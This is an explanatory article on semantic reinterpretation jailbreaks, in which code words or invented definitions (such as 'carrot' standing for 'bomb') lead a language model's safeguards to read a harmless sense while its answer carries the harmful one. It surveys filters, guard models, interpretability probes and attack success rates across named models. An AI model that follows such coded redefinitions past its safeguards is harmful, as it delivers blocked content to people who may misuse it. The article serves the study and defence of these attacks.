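# Semantic reinterpretation attacks on language models

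## What changes when a model reads a word differently

A semantic reinterpretation attack gets past a language model's safety measures by changing what the model takes a word to mean. The safeguard responds to a harmless meaning, but the model's answer contains the content the safeguard is meant to block. An attacker can change the meaning through the surrounding text, using code words, slang or invented definitions, or by feeding the model learned lists of numbers in place of words.

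Semantic reinterpretation attacks are a kind of jailbreak, an input that gets a model to break its own safety rules. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a jailbreak as a transformation in which someone turns a request the model would refuse into a different prompt. The jailbreak succeeds if the response does what the original request asked for. The transformation may add persuasion, a role to play or a string of nonsense characters. A reinterpretation attack changes the referent of a word, the thing or idea the word stands for in a given text.

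### Words as numbers

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Carrot" may be a single token, while a rare surname may be split into four or five. Each token has a stored list of numbers, called its embedding, which is the same wherever the token appears. "Crane" enters the model with the same embedding whether the sentence is about a wading bird or a building site.

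The difference arises afterwards, as the model passes the numbers through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every token's list by mixing in information from other tokens (in chat models, the ones that came before). A token's list after a given layer is called its hidden state. If "marsh" and "nest" came earlier in the text, the hidden state of "crane" should shift towards the bird meaning over successive layers. The model uses the hidden states from the top layer to compute which token is likely to come next, and writes its answer one token at a time.

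A word has no single meaning inside a model. It is represented first by an embedding and then by a series of hidden states, and the early ones may contain little of the context. A safeguard can act on the letters, an intermediate hidden state, or the finished answer, and the word does not necessarily refer to the same thing in all three.

### What safeguards act on

The crudest safeguard is a keyword filter, which looks only at spelling and blocks any text containing a word on its list.

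In refusal training, developers train the model on examples until it declines harmful requests without a separate checker. The same network writes both the refusals and the answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, describe the traditional version as a binary decision about the prompt, in which the model should comply fully if the prompt is safe and refuse if it is unsafe.

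A guard model is a second model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Guard models differ in what they read. An earlier system from the AI company Anthropic had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with its prompt. The final version of the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. The rate has to be low because people often use words in odd ways, and a guard model that blocked every odd use would be unusable.

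Developers can combine these measures. Xu and colleagues group defences by where they apply: filters before the model, safety instructions that the operator places before the conversation, further training, interventions while the model is generating, and filters on the finished answer. Different evidence about what a word means is available at each position.

### Three ways to get a word past a rule

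A chatbot's operator might forbid it to give advice about bicycles. The rule is silly, but it can stand in for a serious one.

A harmless word can stand for a forbidden thing. For example, two friends might agree to call a bicycle "the carrot", and one of them might tell a chatbot this and ask how to tighten the carrot's chain. "Carrot" is now a code word that no keyword list will contain, but anyone who has followed the conversation knows the question is about a bicycle, and a capable model will interpret it that way too. In *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) got models to treat "carrot" as the name of something dangerous in much the same way.

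A forbidden word can also take on a harmless sense. Bicycle is a brand of playing cards, and a user may want to know how to shuffle a new Bicycle deck. A keyword filter blocks this question, but a better safeguard allows it, just as it should allow photographers to shoot weddings and programmers to kill processes. A user can exploit this by only pretending to use the harmless sense. The user declares that "bicycle" means a card trick, the safeguard accepts this, and the model still gives an answer about brakes and gears. Learned vectors can shift a word toward a harmless sense without any declaration, and researchers have used them to make a model read "bomb" as "bunny".

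A word can also keep its referent while only the setting changes. If a student asks about the gear ratio of a bicycle for physics homework, "bicycle" still means a bicycle, but the homework setting changes the apparent use of the answer. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, a refusal-trained OpenAI model, two versions of a request for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the version worded like an engineering specification but refused the slightly blunter one.

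The homework case supplies an innocent purpose without changing what any word refers to, so it is not strictly reinterpretation. It is relevant because a fictional or professional frame can do both at once, and because the two need different remedies. A safeguard that detects that "the carrot" means a bicycle stops the two friends but not the student, whose reference to a bicycle was already clear. For cases like the student's, OpenAI shifted attention from the prompt to the answer. In training GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness and multiplied the two scores, so a seriously unsafe answer scored zero however helpful it was. Given the engineering-style prompt, GPT-5 withheld the figures and pointed to published standards instead.

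### Codes, ciphers and misspellings

Older tricks hide the form of a word. They include replacing a letter with a digit ("b1cycle"), putting a full stop between every two letters, spelling the word backwards, and writing the request in a language that few safety trainers thought about. These tricks can look like code words, and reports of jailbreaks often mention the two together, but they work differently.

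Cryptographers have long distinguished codes from ciphers. A code replaces whole words or phrases using an agreed list, the codebook. A cipher works on letters, and *Codes and Ciphers*, a text on the US National Security Agency's website, describes it as treating them as symbols without regard to the words they form. "Elcycib" is an unusual spelling of "bicycle", but it still refers to a bicycle. Xu and colleagues describe similar attacks, which reorder tokens or insert separators and spaces but keep the meaning clear to a human reader. A reinterpretation attack keeps a word's normal spelling and changes what the word refers to.

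A checker that recognises base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, can decode it without further help, but it needs a codebook to understand a code word. In a conversation, the codebook is the earlier text. Cunningham and colleagues draw this contrast. Attackers had got models to write about chemical reagents under innocent names such as "food flavorings". A classifier that saw only the answer could not detect the substitution, which was much easier to spot alongside the prompt.

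Disguises can also make a model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions under two attacks that scattered a request in fragments and disguised the output. Its accuracy was 74.2% with no disguise, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Neither attack used a disguise that depended on the prompt for its meaning, so these figures can't be applied to code words. One guess is that redefining a single noun would reduce accuracy less, since models constantly handle nicknames and variable names.

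### Two meanings, four outcomes

In the example of the friend and the carrot, bicycles again stand in for whatever is harmful. If the chatbot reads "carrot" as the vegetable throughout, the friend gets a confused reply about root crops, and the rule against bicycle advice has held. If it reads the word as a bicycle throughout, the rule should apply and the friend should get a refusal. The attack works only if the safeguard responds to the vegetable meaning while the answer uses the bicycle meaning. This is the central puzzle of the subject, and a table makes it easier to see.

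| | The answer rests on the harmless meaning | The answer rests on the harmful meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard acts on the harmless meaning | Harmless answer: the friend reads about vegetables | Harmful output: the friend gets bicycle advice |
| The safeguard acts on the harmful meaning | Needless refusal: the card player gets no help with the Bicycle deck | Correct refusal: the chatbot declines to discuss the chain |

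Yona and colleagues sorted the responses in their experiments into harmful answers, literal answers and refusals, which match three of the four cells. The fourth, needless refusal, is absent because every request they tested had a harmful underlying meaning.

When the safeguard is a separate guard model, the top right cell is fairly easy to explain, because the two models interpreted the text differently. With refusal training, the disagreement has to arise within one network. Yona and colleagues offer two hypotheses for how this happens. The refusal may depend on hidden states from layers where the word still has its everyday sense, or the word may carry a blend of both senses, with enough of the harmful one to shape an answer but too little to trigger a refusal.

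The table rests on an assumption, namely that a safeguard stops whatever it reads correctly. Real safeguards are leakier. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to the small model Llama 2 7B in their original wording, 100 times each, with no trick of any kind. For half of the requests at least one of the hundred answers counted as harmful under the strictest check they used. No word had changed its meaning. A harmful answer is therefore weak evidence of reinterpretation when it stands alone; one also has to show that the two meanings came apart. (The homework case fits the table only if "meaning" covers the purpose of the whole request, because the word itself means the same thing in both places.)

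Content moderation is the one exception to the reassuring result in the top left cell. Websites use models to decide whether a user's post may stay up. The verdict is the model's whole output, so there is no later answer that could turn out to be harmless, and the post was harmful before the model read it. If the model completely misreads the post and allows it, the safeguard has already failed.

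Moderation models fail in this way even without an attacker. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, includes a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but OLMo-2-7B did not. Elsewhere in the benchmark, a harmless remark someone made about themselves was flagged. Of two dedicated guard models, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. The paper on *GLiGuard* (2026), a compact guard model, lists oversensitivity to harmless trigger words and weakness against harmful requests framed as role-play among the model's remaining problems.

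### Counting successes

Researchers report how well an attack works as an attack success rate. Nguyen and colleagues give a common definition:

attack success rate = requests with at least one response that the judge accepts ÷ requests tested

The judge is usually another program, and "accepts" means that it labels the response a successful jailbreak. Other papers use the same name for a different quantity; Yona and colleagues average a graded score over all responses. The result also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a method with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

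The judge matters even more, because a model that misreads a request can give a harmless answer without refusing. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, recalls that early studies counted any response as a success if it did not open with a stock phrase of refusal. By that standard, the puzzled reply about root crops is a successful attack on the bicycle rule. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, put them to three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and translated the responses back. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases under a check for refusal phrases, but in only 2.7% under a judge that also rated how specific and convincing each answer was. In 31 of 50 final responses from one of the models, the model had taken the task to be translation and simply translated the request,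 which the refusal check had scored as harm.

Checking for harmful language does not solve the problem, as Mu points out, because a response can contain offensive words without answering the request, and a dangerous answer can be neutral in tone. Mu compared six more careful judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The best was JADES, which breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and scores each one. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. The second set excluded outright refusals, and human annotators there counted as successful only 64.7% of the responses that the JailbreakBench judge had labelled successful. That set more closely resembles code-word experiments, where many responses are neither refusals nor harmful. Both sets are only in English, and each comes from the developers of one of the six judges, so the ranking deserves some caution.

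A judge also has to know what the request originally meant. Xu and colleagues specify that it should compare the response with the original request and never see the altered prompt, because the alteration may have made the wording unrecognizable. Another survey with the same short title, *SoK* (2025), measured how much this choice affects the results. It gave the HarmBench judge the same saved responses twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the altered prompt, and the share judged harmful differed by 71 to 87 percentage points. The same survey notes that supplying the original request also carries a risk, because the model may have answered a different request.

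## How context changes a word's meaning inside the model

A judge reads only the finished answer, so researchers have to examine the model's hidden states to find out how it interpreted "carrot" while producing the answer.

### From one embedding to many hidden states

In the sentence "Mist lay over the marsh, and the crane took off," the token "crane" enters the model with its usual embedding, a list of numbers that each layer then changes in two steps.

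The first step, attention, adds information from other tokens. From the hidden state of "crane" the layer computes a shorter list, the query. From every token up to and including "crane" it computes two more lists, a key and a value. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value ends up in "crane". Leaving out some scaling steps, and writing d for the length of the query, the calculation is:

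weight of token j = exp(query · key of j ÷ √d) ÷ the sum of this expression over all tokens up to "crane"

new hidden state = old hidden state + the sum of (weight of j × value of j)

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, the first high for birds and the second high for machinery, and "crane" started at (1, 1). If "marsh" has a weight of 0.5 and a value of (2, 0), and the other tokens contribute nothing, the layer adds (1, 0) and "crane" moves to (2, 1). In the second step, a small network processes each token separately. It can add information the model learned in training to associate with hidden states like this one, perhaps something about wings. The next layer starts from the result.

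Real models are larger, and the numbers they keep for each token don't come with labels like "bird". Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers, keeps 4,096 numbers per token and runs 32 attention calculations, or "heads", in parallel in each layer.

Word order matters. In a chat model, "took off" comes too late to affect any hidden state of "crane". If the sentence had opened with "The crane" and mentioned the marsh afterwards, the model could still have identified which crane was meant, but only at a later token, by combining "crane" with the mention of the marsh. So part of the model's information about a word's meaning can be in the hidden states of other words.

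Nicknames rely on the same mechanism. When a friend writes "I oiled the carrot's chain" and later "the carrot has a flat tyre", the model can use "chain" and "tyre" to interpret the next "carrot". Some attention heads, called induction heads, are especially suited to this because they find earlier copies of the current token and retrieve whatever came right after them.

### Old senses kept apart

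Researchers usually check whether a model separates two senses of a word by comparing the word's hidden states in different sentences. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, cite a 2025 result by Teglia and colleagues in which such comparisons reliably distinguished word senses, especially in intermediate layers. Rozner and Shain object that similarity is only correlational evidence, because the hidden states for two senses may differ without the difference affecting what the model does.

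In their own test they damage the model slightly and measure how far the damage spreads. They retrain it on a single sentence so that it prefers the made-up choice "glam" to "duck" in "A duck quacks". Then they look at other sentences containing "duck". If "glam" has also gained ground in "The duck led her ducklings", but not where duck is on the menu or where someone has to duck, the model must have been using something specific to the bird. Their measure of the spread is:

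log [ (P after(glam) ÷ P before(glam)) × (P before(duck) ÷ P after(duck)) ]

If "glam" rises from 0.1% to 1% in some sentence while "duck" drops from 50% to 25%, the spread is log(10 × 2), or about 3.

Rozner and Shain tested the method on the English ending "-er", which turns a verb into a person in "teacher" and an adjective into a comparison in "taller". Using 98 sentences, they scored how well the spread separated the two uses, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The model RoBERTa-large scored 0.89 after training and 0.52 with random weights. They also ran the test on a collection of ambiguous words and on one type of sentence structure, and they report that in every case they found structure only in the trained models. The comparison with untrained models is useful because, as they point out, a popular rival method has found "causal" structure even in networks with random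 weights, which should have none.

These results may not carry over to chatbots. The models in the "-er" and word-sense tests fill gaps in a text using the words on both sides, which a chat model can't do. Plain comparisons of hidden states also depend heavily on the layer. For RoBERTa-large, they separated the two endings with a score of 0.893 in the best layer but 0.657 in the last.

### New relations for familiar words

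Unlike the established second senses of "duck" and "crane", a code word's new sense exists only in the prompt, so the model has to build it while processing the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified version of this process in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*.

Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then wandered from word to neighbouring word and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the resulting string of words. The model's task was to continue the string with a word next to the last one on the grid. The researchers averaged each word's hidden states over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the two directions in which the averages varied most.

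With enough text, the plot for layer 26 looked like the grid. In a second experiment, the words were arranged on a ring, with "apple" and "orange" far apart. At layer 6 the two words were still close together, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By about layer 26 they were on opposite sides.

To put a number on this, they used a quantity from graph theory, the Dirichlet energy:

E = the sum, over all pairs of neighbouring words i and j, of ‖h_i − h_j‖²

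Here h_i is the averaged hidden state of word i, so the energy falls as neighbouring words on the grid develop more similar hidden states. The energy reached its lowest point shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply, so the hidden states rearranged before the predictions became good. Accuracy would have followed a different curve if the model had only copied pairs it had already seen.

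The energy might also fall for a trivial reason. If a layer mixes a little of the preceding word into each word, the hidden states of neighbours on the grid will become more similar because the walk keeps putting those words side by side. The picture would then be a by-product that the model never uses. Park and colleagues partly tested this by shifting the hidden state of the last word in the text along the two plotted directions to the position of a different word. If the grid plays a role in the prediction, the model should continue with a neighbour of that other word. On the grid, its top choice was such a neighbour 57% of the time, compared with 17% with no change and 16% with a random change. Shifting along three directions raised the figure to 68%. They conclude that the directions have some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions.

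Of the experiments by Park and colleagues, the one with the days of the week most resembles a code word, because the new arrangement conflicts with an old one. Models already arrange the days in a circle from Monday to Sunday. Park and colleagues shuffled the order and gave the model pairs of neighbours from the shuffled circle. The first two principal components of the model's representations kept the ordinary week, while the third and fourth showed the shuffled one. With enough examples, the model's predictions still followed the shuffled order. If code words work similarly, a "carrot" that stands for a bicycle may still be represented as a vegetable in the directions where the representations vary most, and as a bicycle in directions where they vary less.

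The grid may not give "apple" a new meaning, because the words on it don't stand for anything. "Apple" has new neighbours but no new referent. Park and colleagues draw on a theory in which a word's meaning is its role among other words, and on that theory new neighbours are a new meaning of sorts. Calling a bicycle a carrot goes further, because "carrot" takes over a whole role, but it is also easier for the model, which already learned that role in training.

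### Reading a hidden state as a word

To show that "carrot" has come to mean "bicycle", researchers need more than a plot of neighbours. Two common tools can help by translating a hidden state into words.

To predict the next token, a language model multiplies the top layer's hidden state by a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, and gets one score for each token in its vocabulary. The highest scores go to the likeliest next tokens. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the same table ahead of time:

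scores = unembedding matrix × hidden state at layer l

The lens takes one hidden state from any layer and ranks the vocabulary as though the model had stopped there. The calculation is quick and needs no second prompt. But the lower layers don't produce hidden states in the form the lens expects, so it often returns fragments of computer code or foreign words. The lens also ranks next tokens, so a sensible result at "crane" might be "flew", and the absence of "bird" wouldn't show that the bird sense is missing.

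Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model itself to translate a hidden state into words. The researcher takes a hidden state from one text and inserts it into a second text. In the version that Yona and colleagues used, the second text is a list in which an arrow leads from each item to a copy of itself, such as "cat" to "cat" and "hello" to "hello". The last item is a question mark with nothing after its arrow. The researcher replaces the question mark's embedding with the hidden state and lets the model continue the text. If the model follows the pattern, it will name whatever the hidden state resembles. The researcher can read the generated text or measure the probability of any particular word.

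Yona and colleagues acknowledge that hidden states from early layers mostly decode as the current token, while those from later layers increasingly decode as the next one. The list also makes some answers more likely than others, and the most faithful reading is often in the top ten rather than first. To correct for this, they run the same list without any overwriting and measure how much each word's probability changes. The copied hidden state also passes through the entire model a second time, so the second run could finish an interpretation that the first run had only begun.

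### "Carrot" layer by layer

Yona and colleagues applied Patchscopes to 29 harmful requests in which a harmless word had replaced the harmful one. Ten sentences with the same replacement preceded each request. The researchers decoded the harmless word in the request at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tracked the probabilities of the harmless word and the harmful word it had replaced.

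On average, the substitute word decoded as itself in the early layers. Its probability then fell while that of the replaced word rose, and in the later layers the replaced word was more probable. At layer 12, where earlier work suggests that refusal is easiest to control, the harmless meaning still dominated. The paper's leading explanation of why refusal fails depends on the replaced word overtaking the substitute only after this layer.

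They used the logit lens on a larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with a single request about building a carrot. The model saw it once in an ordinary setting and once after sentences that used "carrot" for "bomb". These are the lens's top readings at two of the words in the request:

| Layer | "a", ordinary setting | "carrot", ordinary setting | "a", code-word setting | "carrot", code-word setting |
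|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | fragment | fragment | fragment | fragment |
| 40 | simple | fragment | bomb | fragment |
| 55 | simple | blank | bomb | bomb |
| 70 | simple | blank | Car | bomb |
| 75 | simple | blank | bomb | bomb |

The replaced word clearly appears in the lens's output where it otherwise wouldn't. It is harder to tell whether "carrot" loses its original meaning, because the lens never decodes "carrot" as "carrot", even in the ordinary setting.

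The replaced word, "bomb", also appears at "a" fifteen layers before it appears at "carrot". Yona and colleagues interpret this as the new meaning influencing the preceding token. But the lens ranks next tokens, so a simpler reading is that the model predicts "bomb" at "a", before reaching "carrot", because the words "build a" follow several sentences that fit only a bomb.

The same doubt applies to "carrot" itself. "A carrot bomb" is an odd but possible phrase, so in this setting "bomb" might be a prediction of the next word rather than the meaning the model has given "carrot". Patchscopes has the same problem because its readings drift towards the next token in later layers. That drift alone would lower the substitute word's probability, even without a code word.

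A better pair would be one in which the replaced word can't follow its substitute. Yona and colleagues used such a pair in a harmless demonstration, getting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to treat "sleep" as "bake" and "truck" as "cake" at the same time. The model explained how to sleep a truck, and its second step was to preheat the oven. They report no hidden states for that example, but finding "bake" in the hidden states at "sleep" would be difficult to explain as a next-word prediction, because "sleep bake" is hardly English.

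They also claim that the change is precise, because the lens shows "bomb" at the words "a" and "carrot" but not at the neighbouring words "given" and "the". This is weak evidence, because the request continued with "given the context", and "the" is a sensible next token after "given", whatever else the hidden state contains. If later words carried the new meaning, the lens would probably not have shown it.

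On a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lens didn't return "bomb" at any layer. Through much of the upper half of the layers, it returned "-shaped" at "carrot". Yona and colleagues count this as a failure of the lens and a reason to prefer Patchscopes. They may well be right, since the lens is a crude tool. But the published evidence still comes from one tool on a small model and another on a large one, and includes no model on which the two agree.

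### Which requests went into the average

The Patchscopes average includes only requests that the model failed to refuse after the replacement. This selection is reasonable for showing what a successful attack looks like, but it can't show what makes an attack succeed.

The December 2025 version of the paper, which has the layer-by-layer results, doesn't compare the curves for requests the model refused with those for requests it failed to refuse. If both showed the harmless reading dominant at layer 12 and the replaced word ahead later, a late change of meaning couldn't explain why the model refused only some requests. The timing explanation would be much stronger if the replaced word became readable before layer 12 in the refused requests.

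"Failed to refuse" is also a loose criterion, because it covers replies about actual root crops as well as harmful replies. In describing the 29 requests, the paper mentions only that they were not refused.

Yona and colleagues describe the change as gradual, but their curves are averages over 29 requests. These averages would slope gently even if each request flipped abruptly from one meaning to the other, as long as the flips happened at different layers, such as 15, 19 and 24. Curves for single requests would show whether the change is gradual or abrupt. The difference has some practical importance because a safeguard that monitors hidden states could more easily detect a sharp switch at a known layer than a long stretch of mixed meanings.

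### Decoding a meaning and using it

Models almost certainly use the new meaning somewhere. When Yona and colleagues gave ChatGPT fifteen sentences about baking and eating a "zebra" and asked how to make one, it wrote a recipe for a cake. The recipe alternated layers of vanilla and chocolate batter to make stripes. One would expect this if both senses of "zebra" stayed active, but it may also be ordinary baking knowledge, since zebra cake is a real dessert. It is unclear whether the model gets the new meaning from the hidden state that Patchscopes decodes. As it generates each token of the recipe, it can draw directly on "bakery" and "frosting" in the earlier sentences, without going through "zebra".

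Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take this seriously in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They call a representation inert if it can be decoded from the hidden states but doesn't causally affect the response. They repeated Park and colleagues' experiment with four open-weight models and again found the layout of the words in the hidden states. Then they changed where the walk appeared. In one version, it was at the start of the model's reply, and the model continued it. In the other, it was in the user's message, and the model had to name the next word a few formatting tokens later.

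The models reliably named a valid neighbour in the first version but struggled in the second, and longer walks didn't help. Yet the layout was as clear in the hidden states in the second version as in the first, and if anything slightly clearer.

After the walk, the researchers gave the models examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid, and asked them to apply it to a new word. The open-weight models scored about 40% on the four-by-four grid. For a one-step rule, picking at random among the neighbours seen in the walk would score 33%. When the researchers instead gave the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75%, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. The hidden states of the words in the examples also reflected the grid less faithfully than those of the words in the walk.

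This probably applies only in part to code words. A position on a random grid is new to the model, whereas the model learned a lot about bicycles in training. Once the representation of "carrot" has picked up enough of "bicycle", the model should be able to use the rest of what it learned about bicycles. Still, Lepori and colleagues have shown that a new meaning can be clearly readable in the model's representations and have almost no effect a few tokens later, and the evidence from Patchscopes and the logit lens shows only that the new meaning is readable.

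The model's structure may also prevent it from using a meaning that forms late. Later tokens can use the layer-25 representation of "carrot" only from layer 26 onward. If the meaning "bicycle" becomes readable near the final layer, few layers remain to use it. Lepori and colleagues speculate that making new meanings available to earlier layers would help.

A model that reasons in writing before it answers has a way to do this, because once it has written "the carrot is a bicycle", the word "bicycle" enters the first layer like any other token. But results for such models are mixed. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, leading reasoning models of 2025, often did better than the open-weight models when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy collapsed when the words lay on a grid. Without written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro got consistently worse at the tasks, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes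 improved.

The carrot experiments lack the kind of test that Park and colleagues ran on their grid. One could replace the hidden state of "carrot" in the friend's question about the chain with one from a text about gardening, at a layer where Patchscopes decodes the original as "bicycle". If the chatbot then discusses vegetables, its answer depended on that hidden state. If it still discusses bicycles, it was getting the meaning from elsewhere in the text, and the decoded word was at most a side effect.

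The December 2025 version reports no test of this kind. Yona and colleagues published the paper in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The published abstract again describes a shift that "occurs progressively across layers" and does not mention a causal test or a comparison with refused requests.

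## Harmless words made to stand for harmful ones

A text can make "carrot" mean "bicycle" without defining the word. Suppose a story contains the sentence "She chained the carrot to the railings", followed by "Later she pedalled the carrot home". Most readers will understand by the second sentence that the carrot is a bicycle, and a capable language model usually will too.

A little probability shows why so few words are enough. By Bayes' rule, the chance that "carrot" has a certain referent is proportional to:

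chance of that referent beforehand × chance of sentence 1 given that referent × chance of sentence 2 given that referent

Say that "carrot" means the vegetable 98% of the time, and a bicycle or a motorbike 1% each. A writer might chain up a bicycle in 1 sentence out of 10, a motorbike in 1 out of 20 and a vegetable in 1 out of 10,000. For pedalling home, use 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but they lead to the following:

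| Referent of "carrot" | Beforehand | After the railings | After the pedalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable | 98% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| Bicycle | 1% | 63% | 99.5% |
| Motorbike | 1% | 31% | 0.5% |

This sum shows how one sentence can outweigh a word's usual meaning if it fits that meaning badly enough, though a model doesn't necessarily do the sum. A sentence like "She had always wanted a carrot" fits all three referents about equally, so it gives almost no evidence about which one is meant. The final question is also evidence, since a question about how to tighten the carrot's chain is unlikely to be about the vegetable.

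People rely on the same kind of inference. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes how players on the gaming platform get insults past the chat filter with shortened substitutes. In one pattern, the filter blanked out part of a message and the player then sent a letter or two in place of the blocked word, which other players could understand from the earlier messages. In another, the player put the substitute in a stock phrase that only one swear word fits.

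### Invented codes and shared codes

When a prompt introduces an invented code word, the surrounding sentences explain what it means, whereas members of a community already know the meanings of their own code words. An outsider who sees one of the community's terms in isolation may be unable to interpret it, and so may a model if its training data didn't cover the term.

*IYKYK* (2025) tested how well models can work out the meaning of extremist forum vocabulary from context. Seeing one example post greatly improved the models' definitions of terms from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. Ten posts helped little more, bringing the share of correct definitions to 73.5%. Models still couldn't define some terms, such as an acronym for a phrase that can't be guessed from how people use it. A single post could also lead a model to a definition that fitted that post too closely.

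Shared codes also tend to keep some link with what they stand for, probably because people have to learn and remember them. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), a classification of coded language, includes euphemisms (softer words for taboo things), emoji that look like what they stand for, and deliberate vagueness, where the speaker names nothing and trusts the audience to work it out.

Codes invented in a prompt seem to need no such link. Yona and colleagues tested one harmful word with five substitutes from each of four word classes. The average scores were 53.2% for nouns such as "table", 52.4% for pronouns such as "they", 55.6% for adjectives and 54.8% for verbs. The result is narrow because the test used only one harmful word, but it suggests that the context mattered more than the choice of substitute.

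The two kinds of code also have opposite aims. Forum members and Roblox players use code words that other people will understand but moderation software won't. Someone attacking a chatbot needs the model to understand the code word. A poor grasp of coded language therefore weakens content moderation but gives a chatbot some protection.

### Coded complaints in Chinese reviews

Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, measured how well models handle codes that people actually use. Some Chinese-speaking customers hide complaints in Google Maps reviews so that the business, or a translation program, will miss them. For example, they write "newspaper eat" to mean "not tasty" because the Chinese for "not tasty", *bu hao chi*, sounds like *bao chi* when said quickly, and *bao* can mean "newspaper".

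The researchers collected 7,744 Chinese-language reviews, mostly of American businesses, and found coded language in 900 of them. They started with 23 known examples and all 5,391 Chinese reviews in a restaurant data set, then built a dictionary of coded expressions. They repeatedly searched a larger collection for these expressions, checked the results by hand and added new expressions to the dictionary until they found no more. Two annotators agreed almost perfectly on which reviews were coded.

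Each model had to decide whether a review contained coded language. The table gives its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that were correct with the share of coded reviews it found (1 is perfect). In a second task, the models guessed the reviewer's star rating. The error is the average squared difference between the guessed and actual ratings, so a guess that is off by two stars counts as 4. "Decoded" reviews are the coded reviews with the intended words put back.

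| Model | Detection F1 | Rating error, ordinary reviews | Rating error, coded reviews | Rating error, decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.56 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 0.89 |

All five models made larger errors on coded reviews than on ordinary ones. Wan and colleagues conclude that the code hides clues to the reviewer's opinion, but coded reviews also had lower ratings and might be harder to score for other reasons. The last two columns are a fairer test because they cover the same reviews. Decoding helped the two small models a lot and GPT-5-mini somewhat. It made practically no difference to Gemini and DeepSeek, so the code itself can't explain much of their extra error.

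In the category closest to "carrot", the coded form is itself an ordinary expression, so it gives less warning that anything is hidden. For example, *chao ji*, "fried chicken", stands for a near-homophone that means "super". DeepSeek-V3.2 identified this category with an F1 of only 0.47, compared with 0.59 for sound-alikes that make no sense as written.

Most of the codes in the set depend on sound, however, and Wan and colleagues excluded jargon unless the writer had disguised its meaning with an explicit encoding. A model may fail on "newspaper eat" because it doesn't know Mandarin pronunciation well, which doesn't affect whether it can follow a story about a carrot with pedals. The reviews also end in 2022, and the dictionary method tends to miss unrecorded codes, so models might do worse on new ones.

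False alarms would also be more of a problem in practice. Only 19 of the 5,391 restaurant reviews, or 0.35%, were coded, whereas coded reviews make up nearly 12% of the full set. Gemini caught 92% of the coded reviews, and 67% of its alarms were correct. If it kept the same error rates on the restaurant reviews, only about 1 alarm in 20 would be correct. (The true figure is probably better, because the full set contains extra reviews that the search picked out for looking coded.)

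### How often the carrot attack worked

Yona and colleagues tested invented codes on chatbots with safety training. They took the 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, and had a language model simplify each one until only one concept made it harmful. They then replaced that concept with a harmless word and put the request after sentences that used the word to mean the harmful concept.

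A judge model recorded whether each answer was a refusal and rated how convincing and specific it was. The averages were:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16% |
| o1 | 15% |

All four models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times. The scores are average ratings, so 31% could mean that 31 of every 100 answers were perfect for the attacker, or that 62 were mediocre. The judge had instructions to choose the higher rating when in doubt, which pushed the scores up. But it also had instructions to give no credit for answers about the literal vegetable, which avoids the error of counting every non-refusal as a success.

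The raw model Llama-3-8B, without the training that turns it into a chatbot, scored 47%, well below the chatbot version's 88%. The raw model probably scored lower because it often failed to write a usable answer, since it has learned to continue text and not to follow instructions. Greater caution is a less likely explanation, because it would mean that safety training had made the model less safe.

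Yona and colleagues also ran a more informative comparison on a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters. With one context sentence, the attack scored about 75%, while the same requests in plain words scored 28%, so the code word accounts for perhaps 47 points of the 75. They also tried ten context lengths for each request and obtained 90% when they counted success at any length. The attacker gets ten chances under this measure, and even so, some requests failed or scored poorly every time.

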